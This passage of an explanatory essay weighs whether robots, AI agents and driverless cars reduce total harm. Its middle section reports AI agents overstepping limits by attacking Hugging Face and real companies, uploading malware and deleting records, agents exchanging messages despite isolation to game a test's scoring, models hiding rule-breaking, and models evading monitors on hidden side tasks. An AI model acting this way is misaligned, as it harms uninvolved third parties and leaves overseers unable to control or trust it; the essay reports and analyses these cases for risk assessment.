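Whether Amazon's robots reduced total harm depends on how many non-severe injuries equal one severe injury. Call that number w. If a group of workers would have had S severe and N non-severe injuries without robots, then:

harm without robots = wS + N

harm with robots = 0.60wS + 1.77N

Harm falls if the severe injuries avoided outweigh the non-severe ones added, that is, if 0.40wS is greater than 0.77N. Rearranged, the condition is:

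w > 0.77N / 0.40S, or about 1.9 × N/S

If severe and non-severe injuries were equally common to begin with, robots reduced harm as long as one severe injury is worse than 1.9 non-severe ones, even though the total number of injuries would rise by about 18%. If non-severe injuries were three times as common as severe ones, a severe injury would have to be more than 5.8 times as bad as a non-severe one for robots to have reduced harm.

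Compensation claims give a rough idea of how many non-severe injuries a severe one should count for. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined 1,076 claims for injuries involving robots, mostly in factories. The median cost was $10,384 for claims with at least eight days off work and $446 for claims with less time off or none. By cost, a severe injury therefore counts for about 23 non-severe ones. The claims with less time off or none were 5.8 times as common. In a workplace with that ratio and the changes seen at Amazon, robots would have reduced harm if a severe injury counted for more than about 11 non-severe ones, and 23 is well above that.

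That result is less secure than it looks. The Ohio threshold is eight days off work, while the Amazon study counted an injury as severe after any missed day, so Amazon's severe injuries were probably milder on average. Claim costs also cover treatment and lost wages but not pain, and a strain can hurt for years without causing missed work. Strains aren't always the cheaper injuries, either. In Ohio, claims for overexertion, such as back pain from loading parts into a robot's work area, cost $10,121 on average, nearly twice as much as claims in which someone hit, or was hit or caught by, an object or machine. The evidence suggests that Amazon's robots probably did reduce total harm, though by much less than the 40% fall implies, and that they left many workers with a higher chance of a lasting strain.

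Some research outside warehouses is more favourable to robots. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots lowered the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. They also cite international research on developing countries, where injury rates rose in the first years after companies introduced robots and fell later as safety regulation caught up. If that pattern is general, some of the added harm is temporary. Robots can also remove harm outright when they leave no one in the danger zone. Noble Machines, a Californian company, is developing a humanoid robot for work close to toxic chemicals and heavy machinery.

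### Robots behind fences

The first industrial robots did die casting, spot welding and materials handling, mainly in car plants. They moved people away from molten metal, sparks and heavy parts. But they also introduced a new hazard, a strong, fast arm that could hit or crush anyone within reach, so factories fenced them off.

A fence protects workers only while they stay outside it, but someone has to clear jams and repair the robots. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the first robot-related death reported in the United States, at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. Robots there fetched parts from shelves, and the automated inventory system had a problem. Posch also describes workers who died in 1981 and 1984 after crossing the fences around robot arms.

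Such deaths are rare. Suresh and colleagues cite a count of 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. For their own study, which better covers less serious injuries, they searched Ohio's claims for words such as "robot" and "automated guide", found 2,399 possible cases, and had three people read each description. Of the 1,076 confirmed cases, 58% involved injury from contact with an object or equipment, and 21% from overexertion. At least 19% happened while the robot had no power. Six people who could never work again accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

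Robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and those involving at least eight days off work fell by 61%. The researchers credit better safety standards and better technology, which is plausible, since companies worldwide were installing many more robots. But they had no reliable figures for the number of workers, so they could not calculate rates. Most very large employers insure themselves and don't appear in the data. In manufacturing, claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories for part of the year. The claims also cover only injuries involving robots, not those robots prevented, so they can't show whether robots make work safer overall.

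The claims give some support to the idea that harm falls on other people. Temporary workers in manufacturing made 98 of the claims, about 9%. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often know the site less well and have had too little safety training. Another 56 claims came from machinery mechanics, a job that exists partly because machines break down. Without knowing how many people in each group worked near robots, we can't tell whether their risk was higher than that of permanent production staff.

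### Arms that share space with people

Some newer robot arms work beside people without a fence. Some are slow and light enough that a bump should not injure anyone, and others use sensors to slow down or stop when a person approaches. They can take on the tiring work in jobs that need both a person and a machine, such as holding a heavy part while someone fastens it. But contact becomes a normal event, and even a slow, light arm can injure someone if it holds a sharp tool or pins a hand against a table.

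The Ohio study does not show that these arms are especially dangerous, even though the researchers classed 76% of the claims as collaborative. They counted as collaborative any assembly, material handling, inspection or welding that a robot and a worker did together. Many of these cases probably involved ordinary industrial arms, since claims were already high in 2001 and safety standards for arms in shared work date only from 2012 and 2016. In 55% of the claims, the description did not make clear whether the robot had a cage.

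Better sensing now lets companies remove the fence without slowing the arm. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced safety certification for an arm that moves at up to 10 metres per second with no fence and adjusts its speed when its sensors detect something nearby. A 5-kilogram load at that speed carries 250 joules of kinetic energy, a hundred times as much as at 1 metre per second. People near the unfenced arm are therefore safe only while its sensors work. If the sensors miss someone, the blow is far worse than one from a slow arm, which is gentle even when its sensors fail.

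### Robots that move around

Mobile robots spare people long walks and a good deal of driving, but they also bring the hazard to wherever people are. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, describe a 2015 death at a water-bottling company in Washington State that used driverless forklifts. The forklifts had sensors that stopped them when something was in the way, and they restarted automatically once the way was clear.

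One of the forklifts stopped and sounded its alarm, apparently because a piece of plastic had caught on its forks. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull the plastic out, without first pressing the emergency stop. The sensors did not cover that spot. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its job, lowered the forks and crushed him.

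As far as the investigators' account shows, the forklift worked as designed, and the manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop. But the ability to restart without help, which makes a driverless forklift useful, also made clearing an obstruction deadly. A forklift with a driver has other dangers, but it does not normally restart by itself when someone clears its path.

### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid dangerous

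Walking humanoids could remove the strains that earlier warehouse robots did not, but they add a new hazard because they can fall on someone. Digit 5, which the US company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, can repeatedly lift 50 pounds. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, that covers every lift one person would do alone under OSHA's rules.

Unlike a fixed arm, a two-legged robot falls over when its power goes off, because its motors must keep making small corrections to hold it upright. Digit 5, one such robot, weighs 129 kilograms. If its weight is centred about 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases roughly 1,100 joules, as much as a 58-kilogram sack dropped from 2 metres.

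Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety measure that created a hazard. The company added an external safety controller to an early version of its Digit robot, but the robot fell over if it lost communication with the controller. The company then put a safety computer on board and gave the robot a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that after someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a stable halt, and then the power goes off.

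A controlled stop needs a working battery, working joints and enough time. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 176-pound humanoid will collapse onto itself if a joint fails and it can't regain its balance, so that it falls across a smaller area. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem by mounting its robot's arms on a heavy wheeled base. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, but many warehouses have level floors, where legs add a hazard for little benefit.

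Until now Agility's customers have kept Digit behind barriers. Digit 5 is meant to work without them, using AI and several kinds of sensor to detect people. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* says the robot steps aside or waits when someone is at a distance, and can fold its legs and sit down when someone comes very close. Sitting is sensible because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall. But these responses depend on detecting the person, whereas the transparent wall around the old Digit also protected people the robot failed to detect.

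The makers who spoke to Mint knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. So far, this is weak evidence that humanoids are safe. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. That is about what 32 full-time workers do in a year, and the robots did their commercial work behind barriers. Use is growing quickly, though. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.

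### What the standards cover

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers how a factory installs and uses it. Force and pressure limits for contact with people used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition absorbed that document and replaced the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new wording makes sense, because whether a robot arm is safe to work beside depends on the tool it holds and the job it does.

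ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as BSI noted. The draft standard for robots that must balance themselves, on legs or wheels, is ISO 25785-1. In June 2026 it was at the committee-draft stage, with the expert committee still reviewing the text before a later vote by ISO's member countries. An official who works on the standard expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

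Agility plans to sell Digit 5 generally by the end of 2027, so customers may be using it without barriers before the standard exists. ISO also limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply in homes or to customers in shops. A second part, on how to integrate these robots into a workplace, will follow separately. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found a similar lag in research, with most of the work on physical safety and less on standards or cybersecurity.

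Meanwhile, OSHA's rules apply to robots in American workplaces, and the European Union's new machinery regulation takes effect in early 2027. But there is no agreed international test that a buyer could ask for to check whether a particular humanoid can fall safely.

### Robots that take instructions from large AI models

A conventional robot arm repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. Developers now also build robots around large AI models, which use camera images and a spoken or written request to work out the steps or movements needed. Such a robot can do jobs that nobody programmed in advance. It may also recognise dangers that a simple distance sensor would miss, such as a pan handle sticking over the edge of a stove or a child reaching for cleaning fluid.

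The same flexibility lets people ask for harmful things. Someone could tell the robot to block a fire exit or take away a person's walking frame. Other requests are harmful only in context, such as "put the bottle on the low table" when the bottle holds bleach and a toddler is in the room. A robot that can only stack plastic bins has almost none of these hazards, because it can't carry out such requests.

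Researchers who tested such models in 2025, often in simulation or with written scenarios, generally found that the models could identify many physical hazards when asked about them but also agreed to some plainly harmful instructions. The models refused less reliably when the tester disguised the purpose of a request or when the danger depended on the surroundings. These tests show what a model will attempt, but they don't give an injury rate because they provide little evidence about how often real users would make such requests or whether the robot could physically carry them out.

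Engineers usually respond by putting a separate safety system between the AI model and the motors. Agility's onboard safety computer can step in if the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision, and Nvidia sells a system that stops a robot when its sensor data suggest danger. These systems are good at limiting a robot's speed and force and keeping it away from people, which matters in any collision. But a robot can carry bleach to a toddler slowly and gently, without touching anyone, and a controller that checks only speed, force and distance would not stop it.

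## The case that better AI agents fail less often but do more damage

An AI agent does harm by deleting files, changing programs, sending messages or breaking into other computers, so a physical fence can't contain it as it can a robot arm. The damage depends on how skilled the agent is and what it can access. Pessimists accept that better agents make fewer bad decisions, but they expect total harm to rise because people give better agents bigger jobs and because these agents have the skill to carry out the bad decisions they do make.

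In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, said much the same about its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers and users intend. The card also says that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far. Anthropic kept it from general release, largely because of its skill at hacking, and offered it to organisations that maintain important software.

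### A better guide on a harder climb

Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but is hired for harder climbs and takes clients to more dangerous parts of the mountain. The added danger can more than cancel out the extra care.

Anthropic described three ways a more capable AI model can do more damage even though it fails less often. It can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or badly misunderstands a request. It often picks methods that an ordinary user would not think of, so someone glancing over its work is less likely to spot a problem. And because it usually succeeds, people give it more independence and more powerful tools, and check it less.

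As with extra robotaxi miles, the added risk depends on what the work replaces. If the clients would have tried the hard climb with a novice, hiring the expert makes them safer.

Anthropic's staff saw early versions of Mythos Preview go wrong on some of the harder tasks. A researcher asked one version to stop a single test on a shared server, and it shut down all similar tests, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page when a colleague had wanted it kept private. In rare cases, early versions also tried to hide that they had broken a rule.

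Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Its monitors found attempts to bypass restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they checked, which could still mean up to 100 attempts per million responses. The company was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. On tests that separate a model's tendencies from its abilities, even these early versions looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore attributed the added risk to greater ability and new uses.

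### Attempting harm and succeeding at it

In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, the company separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Adding the amount of use and the size of the harm gives a version of the expected-harm sum:

expected harm = tasks × chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

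Suppose a new agent attempts something harmful half as often per task as the old one. Also suppose that each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, each success does twice the damage, and people give the agent three times as many tasks. Expected harm would be 0.5 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 15 times as high. The lower attempt rate would reduce total harm only if the other three factors multiplied to less than two.

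Anthropic did this in words, without a figure for either chance. It looked at six routes to catastrophe through its own systems, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding a weakness in code for a later model to use. It left out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so readers can learn little from the rating about everyday damage such as a wiped database.

Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six routes. It had found no sign of a hidden goal, but the model's tendency to work around obstacles could, in an extreme case, leave a permanent security hole as a side effect. If the model did attempt one, Anthropic expected its monitors to produce evidence of flagrant misbehaviour along most routes, though it thought the model could probably get past at least one of the barriers around the company's most independent agents.

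Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It was very low because the model would have to both attempt harm and succeed. It was higher than before because the model was more skilled, more independent and better able to act without detection. The jump in ability was also larger than in earlier releases, so good behaviour by earlier models was weaker evidence about this one. Anthropic concluded that keeping its safeguards at the same standard would not stop risk from rising, and that they had to improve faster as models became more capable.

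### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Two staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Shivam (2026), parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure were compromised.

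The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Many had a task that a flaw in the test made impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, more than to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This account comes from the agents' written reasoning, which the investigators had to sift largely with AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

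The incident fits the pessimists' case well. An agent that gives up on an impossible task is useless but harmless, whereas these agents had the persistence and skill to keep looking. As a group, they also reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run experiments. Testing a single agent would therefore have understated what the group could do.

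### Claude on real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded malicious software to the public site where most Python programmers download code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke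 into outside systems.

Anthropic found that the models in all four cases were trying to complete the exercise. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them continue the attack. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It withdrew that view after it edited Mythos 5's records to make the real setting clearer and found that the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

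These incidents support only part of the claim that better agents fail less often but do more damage. Mythos 5's attack took unusual skill and persistence. But Opus 4.7, an older and less capable model, deleted the records, so the damage depended on what a model could access as well as its skill. Mythos 5 also had worse tendencies than the other models Anthropic tested, so it isn't an example of a well-behaved model whose rare failures are severe.

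The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, in a search of about 141,000 records where it thought the model could have reached the internet, or roughly one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Such situations were rare, and the low overall rate is reassuring only while they stay rare. Long tasks with open access to the internet make them more likely.

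In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain this case. After the incidents Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside groups and briefly paused its own. Meanwhile it added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

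### How Anthropic's rating changed

The "very low" rating lasted until August. In June, Anthropic (2026) first printed "low" in its summary for Mythos 5, then corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed assessment. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment tests and was still sometimes reckless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, repeated the April pattern on a smaller scale, rating the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnets. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new alignment concerns.

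Anthropic then raised its rating to "low" in a 14 August risk report covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It kept that rating in September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic explained that the incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain, although it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating.

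So the rating rose because Anthropic had learned that its knowledge was less reliable than it had thought. That is a good reason to raise it, because the pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, and any estimate based on such tests should change when they miss something important.

In the August report, Anthropic also refined its risk calculation, multiplying the probability of a misaligned act by the expected harm and by the share of harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted the formula as true by definition but doubted that anyone could measure its terms. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would reveal widespread misbehaviour, but thezvi replied that the company had missed the open internet connection in about 141,000 runs until OpenAI's troubles prompted a search.

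Thezvi also objects that the August report concentrates on intentional harm, while much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental. METR's findings on motive support this. An agent that breaks into a company to find out how a test works has no plan against that company, so a search for hidden hostile goals would find nothing.

### The argument from weakness

Developers used to make a simpler argument, that their models were too weak to do serious harm. A model that loses track of its work after an hour can't carry out a sabotage plan that takes weeks. Its chance of success is close to zero, so the expected harm is too, however often it tries. This argument doesn't require developers to work out the model's intentions, which are much harder to test than its abilities.

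This argument was sound for the harms it covered. Anthropic (2025) used a version of it for Claude Opus 4 and found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, highly reliable work and evading detection, but less reassurance against others. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still cited limited reliability on complex tasks as part of its argument.

The argument weakens once models pass the tests meant to show what they can't do. In the same month, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found the case inadequately supported. The conclusion may still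 have been right, but such a survey is much weaker evidence than a test that the model clearly fails.

Being bad at one skill also doesn't stop an agent from causing harms that don't require it. A reckless agent, for example, can do damage openly if nobody is watching in time. Anthropic had been reassured by its models' poor ability to act in secret, but in the four hacking incidents the models harmed outside systems without trying to conceal what they were doing.

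Unreliability also made people check AI agents' work. In April, Anthropic said it did not trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review or other checks. It considered this a moderate protection against sabotage, but expected the protection to weaken as models became more reliable.

The remaining comparison is between the model and its monitor. In one set of tests, models tried to complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor that Anthropic used in April. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 succeeded against a stronger, newer monitor 22% of the time when it answered without written reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Better monitoring had roughly kept pace when the model reasoned in writing, but had fallen behind when it didn't. A developer can still argue that a model is too weak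 to escape notice, but has to make that argument again for every new model and monitor.

### Software security on both sides

Much of the case for accepting the added risk rests on software security, where finding a flaw is the first step to repairing or exploiting it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of a large set of known flaws in real software from a short description, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. The gap in exploiting flaws was far wider. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a later version of the test that left out some of the browser's defences.

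The abilities to find software flaws and to exploit them don't always rise together. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of cases in one Anthropic test, nearly matching Mythos 5's 80%, but built working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with Mythos 5's 13. A developer may therefore be able to offer most of the defensive benefit with much less of the offensive skill. The separation is imperfect, since Opus 5's security skills improved even though Anthropic had deliberately left hacking out of its training.

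Defenders already use these skills. Opus 4.6 found the flaws in the Firefox test during a joint project with Mozilla, the browser's maker, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version before Anthropic built the test. Anthropic also offers its Enterprise customers a tool, based on Mythos 5.1, that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review.

But a repair helps only the people who install it, and attackers can go on using a known flaw against everyone else. Attackers can also use other models if developers withhold the strongest ones. Anthropic's (2026) report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 described cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic considered the speed and breadth that AI gives to every stage of an attack a more pronounced danger than the mass production of exploits. The security benefits are real, but nobody has yet measured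 them against the harm from successful attacks on a common scale.

### Better training and better scores

Anthropic first responded to the worry about Mythos Preview by saying that it had already trained away the worst behaviour. It said the severe incidents came from early versions and that it had seen none of that severity in the final one. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, also note that the final version improved, but reckless behaviour had not disappeared.

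Good evidence links severe misbehaviour to flawed training tasks. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to raise its score. Neither the same model before that training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. Removing flawed tasks should therefore reduce severe misbehaviour. Anthropic had flagged problems in more than 10% of its training tasks that spring.

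Training can reduce the problem, but a developer can't assume that the next model will keep the improvement. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview, and its behaviour on real systems was worse than any Anthropic had previously reported. The company admitted that it had been producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings. A 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before internal use had also missed that model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during longer work.

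The second reply is that newer models have behaved better in tests. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80%. However, the newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Nobody knows how often they would take them on the real internet.

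Even if the reported fall is accurate, it reduces expected harm only when the other terms, multiplied together, rise by less than about 2.7 times. Some abilities have grown by much more than that between models, as the Firefox results show, and use is growing too. Not all tendencies have improved, either. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. Research is also mixed on which kinds of error shrink as models improve.

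### Whether the benefits justify the risk

In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's benefits, especially for defending software, justified risks that seemed manageable. That may well be right. If the model helps repair widely used software, it makes break-ins harder for both criminals and reckless agents. Limiting its release also helps, because organisations that maintain important software can get much of the benefit while far fewer people use the model. Anthropic also urged the organisations with access not to use it where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

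The judgement is hard to check, however. Anthropic published no estimate of the attacks the repairs would prevent, and a rating such as "very low" can't be subtracted from a count of repaired flaws. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer.

The benefits and harms also fall on different people. A mountain guide's clients choose to climb, but neither Hugging Face nor the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted had agreed to take part in a test. Safer software elsewhere does not make up for the harm to them.

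## The case that a lower total of harm is not enough

Like Hugging Face, pedestrians who share the streets with driverless cars never agreed to the risk. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen of the University of Miami School of Law argue that a car can cut total harm and still be unacceptably dangerous to such people. They accept that total harm should fall, a requirement known as positive risk balance, but add five conditions covering risk transfer, negligence, safety standards, specific dangers and fairness.

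### What the conditions would forbid

Koopman and Widen first want a fair comparison with human drivers, matched for factors such as car age, weather and road type. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest.

Koopman and Widen also object to what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If the same cars would be safer still with a person driving, the computer driver has added harm that is offset in the total by the benefit of the braking system. They cite an analysis by the researcher Noah Goodall, in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off.

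The condition on *risk transfer* would forbid a car that reduces deaths overall but increases them in an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one such as children or road workers. It also applies within a single crash. Koopman and Widen suggest that when a car predicts it will hurt someone, it should not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. It would not be allowed to swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers.

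The *negligence* condition would forbid driving that would be negligent if a person did it, such as running a red light. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get a "coupon for one free homicide", and they want the law to hold the manufacturer responsible as it would a driver.

A car must also drive defensively. In an example based on a 2022 robotaxi crash, an automated car turns left at night across the path of a speeding car. It expects the speeding car to turn, because that car is in a turn-only lane. When the other car keeps coming, the automated car stops in front of it. The company blames the speeding driver, but Koopman and Widen would count the crash against the automated car, because it could have waited. They ask that automated cars do better than human drivers both on crashes they cause and on all crashes.

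Requiring companies to follow *safety standards* would stop them from releasing a car based on test miles alone. The United States has roughly one road death per 74 million miles driven. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming one to three million miles. Even Waymo's 271 million miles would include only about four deaths at the national rate. Until a company has driven enough miles to measure its death rate directly, sound engineering practice is one of the few reasons to trust its safety forecasts.

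The condition on *specific dangers* would forbid a serious defect no matter how good the car's overall record is. American recalls normally deal with a particular behaviour or part, and rarely with a car's total crash rate. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled cars that rolled through stop signs.

*Fairness* is the vaguest condition, and Koopman and Widen mostly raise open questions about it, such as whether companies should test prototypes in poor districts, where injured people would probably win less compensation. They argue more firmly that companies should not use test drivers to take the blame. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the test driver received supervised probation, while Uber faced no criminal charge, even though investigators found profound failings in its safety culture.

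### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 15 of them pedestrians. Automated cars then replace all the human drivers, with these results:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| Everyone else | 85 | 50 | −35 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20 |

A rule about totals would allow the cars because 20 fewer people die, but a rule that protects each group would forbid them because pedestrian deaths double. These numbers aren't enough to apply a negligence rule, which depends on how people died. If six of the pedestrians died because cars ran red lights, the negligence rule would forbid the cars until the maker fixed the fault. If all 30 stepped out from behind parked vans, too late for even a careful driver to stop, it would allow the cars.

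The negligence rule can also forbid a car that the other two rules would allow. Another model might cut total deaths to 50 and pedestrian deaths to 10, but kill two of those 10 pedestrians by running red lights.

The number of extra deaths under the group rule depends on the alternatives. If the city goes back to human drivers, 20 more people die each year. But suppose engineers can bring pedestrian deaths back down to 15 by making the cars slow down near crossings. If this causes five extra deaths among other people, perhaps because the slowing cars are hit from behind more often, the new total is 70, and the redesign is better under both rules. The rules lead to different final designs only if saving the 15 pedestrians causes more than 15 other deaths. They may still give different answers about whether to run the original cars while the engineers work.

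The group rule also needs a list of groups and a threshold. With enough small groups, some will have more deaths in a given year by chance, and the three Waymo cyclist crashes in the IIHS study are too few to show whether cyclists are worse off. Koopman later worded the condition as no "substantive increase" in risk in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, which doesn't specify how large an increase is allowed.

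But claims about totals need evidence too. If the table compared just two years and the true risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in total deaths about 16% of the time, and a gap as large as the one in pedestrian deaths about 4% of the time. The city would therefore have better evidence that the risk to pedestrians had risen than that overall risk had fallen.

### Positive risk balance and absence of unreasonable risk

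The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a Waymo paper, quotes the ISO 26262 definition of unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". A car with a better overall record than human drivers may not meet this definition of safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that SafAD, an industry document, defines safety as absence of unreasonable risk but seems to aim for positive risk balance, meaning less overall harm than human drivers cause, without making clear how the two are linked.

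A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. The car in the example has a positive risk balance but may still pose an unreasonable risk to pedestrians. Koopman gives the opposite case, a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. The fleet might have no particular defect that a regulator could order the maker to repair, but it could make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most drivers, who are older and safer.

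Part of the dispute comes from the meaning of "positive risk balance". Favarò (2021) concluded in *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"* that the term has two possible interpretations, which can complement each other, and that people who don't distinguish them can misunderstand one another's positions. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), including Favarò, described the tension behind that debate in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Some approaches judge a car by its overall results, while others require reasonable performance in each event.

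A car that is at least as safe as human drivers in every kind of situation is also at least as safe in total, provided it does the same mix of driving. The reverse isn't true, because the cars in the example do better than people overall but worse around pedestrians. Someone who requires cars to be at least as safe as people in each kind of situation is therefore already asking for much of what Koopman and Widen want.

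However, no car could meet that test in every event. Kusano and colleagues compare Waymo's cars with a model of a sober, attentive driver. They consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation of every scenario, partly because the model's score is the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, while a real driver has to choose one. But they also call a single target for all scenarios "insufficient". Waymo instead sets minimum scores for groups of similar scenarios, sorted by the type of conflict and by who else is involved, so a high score for avoiding other vehicles can't make up for a failing score with pedestrians.

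UN and EU rules bring the two requirements closer together. They define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competent and careful driver, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains. This baseline is stricter than the average driver, but it applies to overall risk, so it may still allow some groups to become worse off.

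### Whether lives can be added up

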